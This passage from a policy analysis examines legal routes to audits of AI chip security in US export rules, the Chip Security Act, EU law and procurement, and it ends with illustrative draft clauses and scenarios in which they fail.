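A licence condition binds only those involved in that export, and because licensing information is generally confidential, other exporters might never learn what the laboratory had to test. Conditions are therefore better suited to trying out an audit than to establishing a general requirement. The Bureau also has an incentive not to use conditions, given the reported pressure on its staff to approve H200 sales quickly.

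A more general option is to amend the January 2026 laboratory rule by adding security functions to the specifications that an exporter must declare and a laboratory must confirm. The Bureau could do this itself, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts it from the usual requirement to consult the public first. The November rule took effect while the comment period was still open, so an amendment could take effect within months.

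The Bureau hasn't announced such a plan, but it could present the amendment as aligning the rule with its January press release, which mentioned security. The amendment would apply only to China and Macau, and few chips have gone there under the rule so far. It wouldn't be sensible to require a FIPS certificate immediately, given how long the H100's took. A direct test of a few functions would be more realistic.

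### How the Chip Security Act could allow an audit

The June amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The word "reliable" could support an audit. A location report isn't reliable if the chip's owner can copy the key that signs it, so the Secretary of Commerce could accept timed pings only from chips whose key storage an independent laboratory has tested.

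An audit alone couldn't satisfy the Act, because a laboratory report on the Heron's circuits doesn't show where 4,000 Herons are. But the amendment's catch-all allows combinations of mechanisms, so the Secretary could approve pings together with a test of the hardware behind them.

The amendment's clause on "physical changes to hardware" would allow a chip audit. An examiner can read the Heron's design code, rebuild its firmware and attack a few sample chips without changing the product. Even an integrity audit that destroys 299 chips doesn't change the design of the others.

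Measures that make a chip easier to audit, however, can require physical changes, such as polishing the back of every Heron for infrared inspection or removing look-alike cells from the next production run. The amendment doesn't forbid either change, but a Secretary who required one for location verification would be going further than Congress had directed.

The hardest case is a chip that fails the audit. If the fault is in the circuits, the designer can't repair the Herons it has already made, so a rule barring them from export would amount to a demand for new hardware. The Secretary could avoid this by letting the audit result determine how owners account for their chips. Owners could use pings for Herons that passed but would need in-person counts for those that failed.

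The timing requirement limits a chip audit more than the clause on hardware does, because the first rule may require only techniques that are already feasible at enactment. A focused review of the root of trust could qualify, but a complete comparison of an AI chip with its layout could not.

The later "enhancements" give the Secretary more scope. CongressDocket, an unofficial summary of an early version of the bill, describes a similar second stage, in which the Secretary would assess "secondary" mechanisms within a year. The June amendment requires its assessments to cover tampering, so the Secretary could pay laboratories to attack sample chips. This would produce evidence for a later standard without first imposing a duty on exporters.

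### Government purchasing and the White House Accord

A government that buys AI chips can ask for an audit in the contract. An American agency that relied on an H100's confidential computing to protect sensitive data would already have to check the chip's FIPS certificate, and it could also ask for a design review of the root of trust. To make a rule for all agencies, the government would probably have to amend the Federal Acquisition Regulation, its common purchasing rules, and that often takes more than a year.

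The Defense Department could move sooner by naming a certificate for AI chips in the standards that section 224 of the 2020 defence act requires. But its bargaining power is limited. A designer might turn down an order for 500 Herons rather than disclose its plans when private customers are waiting to buy 50,000.

European governments have similar freedom. Article 5 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets member states set extra security requirements for products they buy or use for specific purposes, if the requirements are necessary and proportionate. According to the Act's preamble, they may also impose stricter requirements on the technology used by essential and important organisations, such as large cloud companies. But a member state couldn't ban the sale of every unaudited AI chip, because Article 4 protects the free movement of products that comply with the Act.

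The White House Accord is faster but has no legal force. The companies are due to agree minimum standards by 31 January 2027, and they could promise to keep their unreleased models only on chips that an outside laboratory has tested. Nvidia is a signatory, so both the buyers and the main seller would take part. But nothing in the published commitments suggests the companies intend to include chips.

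### The openings ranked

The table starts with the provisions that need the least further legal action. The dates are estimates of when an audit requirement or examination could begin, assuming officials start work in January 2027. The estimates for the Chip Security Act also depend on the June wording becoming law by the end of 2026.

| Opening | Legal readiness | What is still needed | Earliest likely date | How directly it reaches the chip |
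|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on a US export licence | High | A decision by the Bureau | Early 2027 | Directly, for one export |
| Government purchasing | High | A clause in a contract | 2027 | Directly, for chips bought by that government |
| January 2026 laboratory test | High | An amendment by the Bureau | Mid-2027 | Directly, for exports to China and Macau |
| EU market surveillance | High from December 2027 | An authority willing to investigate | December 2027 | Directly, for chips sold in the EU |
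| EU Code of Practice | Medium | A revision, and developers who sign it | Late 2027 | Through AI developers |
| Compulsory certificate under the Cyber Resilience Act | Medium | A new critical category and a delegated act | September 2028 | Directly, for the whole EU market |
| AI Act standards or common specifications | Medium | A new technical text | 2028 | Through providers of AI systems and models |
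| AI Act certificate presumption | Medium | A certificate for the whole AI system | 2028 | Weakly, as one part of a larger product |
| Chip Security Act, first rule | Low until enacted | The president's signature and a Commerce rule | End of 2027 | Directly, but only to make tracking reliable |
| Chip Security Act, enhancements | Low until enacted | An assessment and a second rule | 2029 | Directly, with more attention to tampering |
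| Revised Cybersecurity Act | Low | Adoption and a suitable scheme | After 2028 | Through a voluntary certificate |
| White House Accord | None; voluntary | Agreement among the companies | 31 January 2027 | Only if the companies choose to include chips |

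## What would a workable clause have to say?

A workable clause would name one part of the chip, probably the root of trust, and one property that a laboratory must confirm. It would specify the edition of any standard it cites and require the laboratory to report failures directly to the regulator. It would also state what happens when the chip, its firmware or the laboratory's owner changes. Lawmakers can borrow much of this wording from existing laws. Integrity is the hardest part to draft because there is no agreed test to cite.

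### Which chips, and which property

An American clause can borrow the Commerce Control List's entries for AI chips, which exporters already use. An EU clause about protecting models would do better to describe what the chip does, such as "a processor that holds a model's decrypted parameters while the model runs". Either clause must also state which parts of the package it covers.

A laboratory can test whether a chip rejects altered firmware from a particular kind of attacker, but it cannot test whether a chip is "secure". In export control the attacker may be the chip's owner, so the clause should assume an attacker who controls the server's software and has physical access to the chip.

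For integrity, the promise has to be narrower, covering only the root of trust and the circuits connected to it.

### Which edition of the standard

EU chemicals law has a good way of dividing the work between a law and a standard. The law itself limits how much nickel jewellery may release. For example, the posts of pierced earrings must release less than 0.2 micrograms per square centimetre a week. The test method comes from CEN, a European standards body. This rule features in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A chip clause could likewise define the property and the attacker in the law and leave only the measurement to a standard.

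The nickel rule refers to "the standards adopted by" CEN without giving an edition. On its face, CEN could change the test without anyone amending the law. Drafters have at least four options:

| How the law cites the standard | Example | When the standard changes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed edition | American federal regulations | The old edition applies until the agency amends its rule | An outdated test stays in force |
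| A dated edition on an official list | EU harmonised standards | The Commission decides whether to list the new edition | The list falls behind |
| No edition | The EU's nickel rule | The new test arguably applies at once | A private body changes the law |
| The "current version" | German smart-meter gateways | Manufacturers must follow the new version | The agency that edits the text weakens the requirement |

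A fixed edition is the safest choice for a chip, as long as the clause also requires the regulator to review it about every two years. The review is needed because methods of attacking chips change much faster than methods of measuring nickel.

### The American rules on citing standards

The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) lets federal agencies incorporate by reference only the approved edition of a publication. Some states write the same limit into their own rules. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Incorporation By Reference* adopts outside rules as of a given date and excludes "any later amendments or editions".

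The Code of Federal Regulations' *What is the proper language of incorporation?* also requires the wording to be precise and complete. The agency must use the words "incorporated by reference" and give the standard's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. It must also make clear that the standard is a requirement and explain where people can examine and obtain copies.

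The Director of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, has to approve the citation. The standard then counts as published in the Register if it is "reasonably available" to the people affected. A confidential audit report on the Heron could not meet that condition, which is another reason to cite a standard instead of a report. The Bureau of Industry and Security can skip public comment on its export rules, but it would still need the Director's approval.

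Circular A-119, from the White House budget office, tells agencies to use voluntary consensus standards, which outside bodies develop through an open and balanced process, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. ISO/IEC 17025 is an obvious candidate for laboratory competence, but there is no obvious candidate for chip integrity, so the Bureau could write its own method. It would have to put that method in the regulation itself, because the Director normally refuses to let an agency incorporate its own publications.

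### The European rules, and who may read the standard

Under Regulation 1025/2012, only the European Commission can request a harmonised standard, and it sets the content requirements and the deadline. If a member state or the European Parliament objects that a standard does not meet the law's requirements, the Commission must decide whether to list the standard in the Official Journal, restrict its listing or withdraw the listing.

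Companies usually have to buy standards, which is a problem when a law depends on them. In 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, and a lower court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the CJEU overturned the lower court's ruling. It held that these standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in disclosing them outweighs the commercial interest in selling them.

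The reasoning applies well to chips. Anyone who wants to challenge a product's presumption of conformity must show that the product doesn't meet the standard or that the standard is unfit for its purpose. A customer who doubted the Heron would have to read the standard to show either.

CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stresses that the judgment leaves copyright intact. That is correct, but only because the court decided the case on other grounds without examining the copyright argument.

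A later ruling matters more for a clause that cites Common Criteria, an international standard. In that case, a Dutch anti-smoking foundation wanted cigarettes tested against limits in an EU directive that relies on ISO measurement methods. On 21 April 2026 the court ruled that people must have free access to such standards, according to IBF Solutions. Clarke-Williams (2026), in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access*, adds that this holds even if intellectual property rights protect the standard, and that the EU would bear the cost. In a separate case, ISO and its sister body IEC had argued that the Commission should have assessed international standards separately from harmonised ones (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025).

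Citing Common Criteria would raise little difficulty over public access, because the countries that run the scheme publish the text free online. ISO/IEC 17025 and the international standard behind FIPS 140-3 are both for sale, so an EU clause that cited either would need a plan for free access. American law requires only that an incorporated standard be "reasonably available", which doesn't have to mean free. But a federal appeals court held in 2023 that Public.Resource.Org could post standards that laws had incorporated.

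The EU rules may soon change. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one, but Parliament and the Council still have to agree. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) links the proposal partly to uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the new regulation would create free repositories of standards and allow wider use of specifications from outside the official European bodies. That could let a chip clause cite requirements such as the Open Compute Project's S.O.L.I.D. The Commission hopes to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, which is still longer than most AI chips stay on the leading edge.

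### Would private bodies be making the law?

Standards committees are unelected, and many of their members work for the companies that will have to follow the standard. If a law makes the committee's text compulsory, those companies are arguably writing their own rules. American courts have taken this problem seriously since 1936, when the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest.

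Citing a fixed edition largely answers the objection in the United States, because the agency reads a finished text before adopting it and the committee can't change the rule afterwards. In 2025 the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in running a federal telephone subsidy because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final decisions.

In the EU, the usual reply is that harmonised standards are voluntary and the Commission controls them. The CJEU supports the claim of control, noting that the Commission requests, supervises and helps to pay for the work. But the court also accepts that other ways of proving compliance may be "difficult, or even impossible" for companies, which undermines the claim that the standards are voluntary.

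Formal control also does little good if outsiders can't see how a committee reached its decisions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) raised this concern in November. The consumer group ANEC wants clearer requests to the standards bodies and wants the Commission to keep final responsibility, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. ANEC's principle that standards should follow political decisions is a good test for a chip clause. Engineers can settle technical questions such as how to photograph a circuit, but a committee of chip designers and cloud companies shouldn't decide whether the chip must resist tampering by its owner, because that is a political question.

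### Who may audit

Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't guarantee independence, since a manufacturer's own laboratory can hold it. There is also no standard method for integrity tests to accredit against. A regulator could instead give each laboratory chips and a layout with hidden differences between them, as the Bochum researchers did, and qualify only laboratories that found, say, at least nine in ten. The test chips would have to be made with the same manufacturing process as the chips the laboratory wants to examine.

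The regulator could ensure the laboratory's independence by assigning it and making the exporter pay. A milder option is to require the exporter to register its laboratory before testing starts. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the laboratory's name and address only before export, so it might never learn that an exporter replaced a laboratory that had failed its chips.

**Foreign audits** raise a separate problem. The January 2026 rule excludes all foreign laboratories. But *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, explains that World Trade Organization rules make international standards the normal basis for technical regulations and conformity assessment. Those rules allow exceptions for national security.

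A sensible compromise is to treat design audits and integrity audits differently. The Heron's design code is the same in Germany and the United States, so an American laboratory could accept a German review after checking the evidence behind it. An integrity audit concerns particular chips, and a sample drawn in Germany proves little about a shipment from California, so domestic laboratories should draw and test their own samples.

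### How many chips, and what the laboratory reveals

A clause can set either the number of chips to open or the chance of detection. A number is easier to enforce. Opening 299 Herons would give a 95 percent chance of catching an alteration present in 1 percent of a large batch, but it would destroy $9 million worth of chips.

Splitting the sample is much cheaper. The laboratory could test whether 299 chips reject altered firmware, a test that doesn't damage them, and open only three. The firmware test would catch an exchanged cell that makes the signature check always succeed, but not one that waits for a secret trigger. Opening three chips could reveal a change in the masks, but if someone had altered only 1 percent of the chips, the three would include an altered chip only 3 percent of the time.

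At $30,000 each, the three opened Herons would cost $90,000, or less than 0.1 percent of the value of a 4,000-chip shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its January rule to bring about 100 more licence applications a year. If each led to one shipment, laboratories would open 300 chips a year, worth $9 million in total.

Trade secrets are easier to protect if the regulator never receives the layout of the root of trust. The designer can show the layout to the laboratory on the designer's premises and file only the layout's cryptographic fingerprint with the regulator. The laboratory can then use the fingerprint to confirm that it has the right file.

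The full report, including failed tests, should go to the regulator in confidence. American officials commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authority. EU institutions must refuse to release documents if doing so would harm commercial interests or the purpose of an audit, unless there is an overriding public interest. The toy standards were released under that exception, but only because they were part of the law. A designer would have a much better case for keeping an audit report confidential, since it isn't part of the law.

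The public certificate can be short. It should identify the laboratory, the hardware revision and the firmware fingerprint, and state which areas the laboratory examined, how many chips it tested and which alterations its method can't detect. Publishing these details wouldn't help a competitor copy the Heron.

### How long the result lasts, and what reopens it

Different findings need different expiry rules. A chip's circuits don't change, so a finding that a batch matched its layout stays true. A finding that the chip resists attack becomes less reliable as attackers learn new techniques, and should probably expire after about two years. A firmware review applies until the designer changes the firmware.

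The clause also has to define which changes require a new audit. If the designer decides whether a change is "major", it may understate the change. Comparing fingerprints of the design files makes the decision more objective. If the files for the root of trust and its connections are unchanged, the earlier design review still applies; otherwise, the laboratory must review the differences. A move to a new manufacturing process should always require new physical attack tests, even if the design code is identical.

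### What follows a failure, and who is liable

The laboratory should report a failure to the regulator within days, and the shipment should wait while a second examination checks for a false alarm. If the failure is real, the regulator needs options besides a ban, such as letting the designer correct the firmware or approving the chips for a trusted buyer with regular in-person counts. If the flaw is in the circuits, refusing the shipment may be the only reasonable option for some destinations.

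American law already punishes anyone who knowingly gives the Bureau false information about an export, but the January rule doesn't set out what a laboratory owes if it was merely careless. A similar question came up in the EU after a French manufacturer filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and a patient sued the German company that had certified the manufacturer's quality system. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants, but had to act on any evidence of a problem. The court left compensation to national law.

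A clause could protect a laboratory from liability if it followed the required method and disclosed the method's limits, and fine or disqualify one that skipped steps. Unlimited liability would drive laboratories away, since few would risk a claim over a $120 million shipment for a fee of perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars, while complete immunity would make them careless. Fines suit export control better than damages because it's hard to put a price on the harm from a smuggled chip.

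### Two illustrative clauses

These drafts are illustrations, and no government has proposed them. The American one would extend the January 2026 laboratory test from performance to integrity:

> **Illustration A: addition to the US laboratory rule**
>
> (1) Before each shipment, a qualified laboratory must certify that the root of trust in the chips it opened matches the layout whose fingerprint the designer filed with BIS, and that the chips it tested reject altered firmware.
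>
> (2) The laboratory must draw its sample at random after final packaging. It must test at least 299 chips, or all of them if there are fewer, and open at least three.
>
> (3) The laboratory must meet the conditions in paragraph (dd)(3)(i), hold accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025:2017 (incorporated by reference), and have passed a BIS blind trial on the same manufacturing process.
>
> (4) The certificate covers only the hardware revision and firmware version it names.
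>
> (5) The laboratory must send BIS every result within five working days. After a failure, the shipment may leave only with BIS's written approval.

A real rule would also need to give the standard's full details and say where to find it. It should take effect only once at least two laboratories have qualified, because otherwise it would stop exports.

The European draft is for an implementing act, which is a rule that the Commission adopts to carry out a law:

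> **Illustration B: article in an EU implementing act**
>
> 1. A provider that relies on an AI chip to keep a model's parameters confidential during use shall use a chip certified at assurance level "high" under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482.
>
> 2. The certificate shall show conformity with the [Protection Profile for AI Chips], version 1.0.
>
> 3. The laboratory that evaluated the chip shall be independent of the manufacturer.
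>
> 4. The provider shall stop relying on the chip if the certificate expires or the issuing body withdraws it.

Paragraph 1 cites the regulation that created EUCC. EU drafters normally read a reference to another EU law as including later amendments, which is acceptable here because the Commission makes those amendments itself. The protection profile doesn't exist yet, and the clause fixes its version because a technical group outside the Commission might write it.

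### A revised version of the chip

Suppose the designer releases a Heron B to correct a memory fault, and an engineer accidentally leaves in a test command that reveals the keys. The designer files the new layout's fingerprint. The laboratory opens three chips, finds that they match, and issues an accurate certificate for a chip that leaks its keys. Illustration A fails because it doesn't require a design audit. It needs another sentence:

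> *BIS may accept a fingerprint only if, in the past two years, a qualified laboratory has reviewed the root of trust and its connections for flaws and attacked sample chips, assuming an owner with physical access. The laboratory may reuse an earlier design review if those parts have not changed.*

Under Illustration B, the evaluation would include a search for flaws, but the wording has a different hole. A provider could buy Heron Bs and present the certificate for the original Heron, since both are arguably the same chip. Paragraph 2 should add:

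> *The certificate shall cover the hardware revision and firmware version that the provider uses.*

### An urgent firmware fix

Researchers find a serious flaw in the Heron's certified firmware, version 3.2, and the designer has version 3.3 ready three days later. Illustration A would let the exporter ship chips with the flawed version and block those with the fix. The shipment can wait a little, because nobody is using the chips yet. Waiting is also safer than shipping an untested fix, since a hostile owner might refuse any later correction. The amendment should therefore stop the old version and speed up the new test:

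> *No chip may leave with firmware that the designer or BIS knows to have a serious flaw. The laboratory may limit its retest to the fix and the functions it affects, and must report within ten working days.*

Illustration B has to deal with chips that are already running customers' models. With the amendment on versions, a provider that installed the fix would immediately be using uncertified firmware. A provider that waited would comply with the clause and leave its models exposed. It needs a grace period:

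> *A provider may install a security update at once and rely on the chip for up to 90 days while the certification body assesses the update.*

Some designers might label ordinary updates as security updates to get the extra time. The certification body would see the code within those 90 days, so a designer couldn't do this for long without being noticed.

### A laboratory bought by a supplier

The company that makes the Heron's memory buys the laboratory that tests the Heron. Illustration A relies on the January rule's conditions, which don't expressly forbid this. The Bureau could disqualify the laboratory, but only if it found out about the sale. Paragraph 3 should add:

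> *No designer, manufacturer, exporter or buyer of the chip, and no supplier of its components, may control the laboratory or own more than 5 percent of it. The laboratory may hold no stake in any of them. It must notify BIS before any change of ownership takes effect.*

The 5 percent allowance keeps small, passive shareholdings from disqualifying a laboratory. The Bureau should also be able to order another laboratory to repeat tests done while the sale was under negotiation.

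Illustration B mentions only the manufacturer, so it has the same hole. It also puts the duty on the wrong company, because a firm that sells recruitment software can't monitor who owns a chip laboratory. The certification body can, so paragraph 3 should instead read:

> *The certification report shall state that no manufacturer of the chip or supplier of its components controlled the laboratory, or owned more than 5 percent of it, during the evaluation.*

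If the memory maker bought the laboratory a year after the evaluation, the Heron's certificate would remain valid, but a different laboratory would have to carry out the next evaluation.
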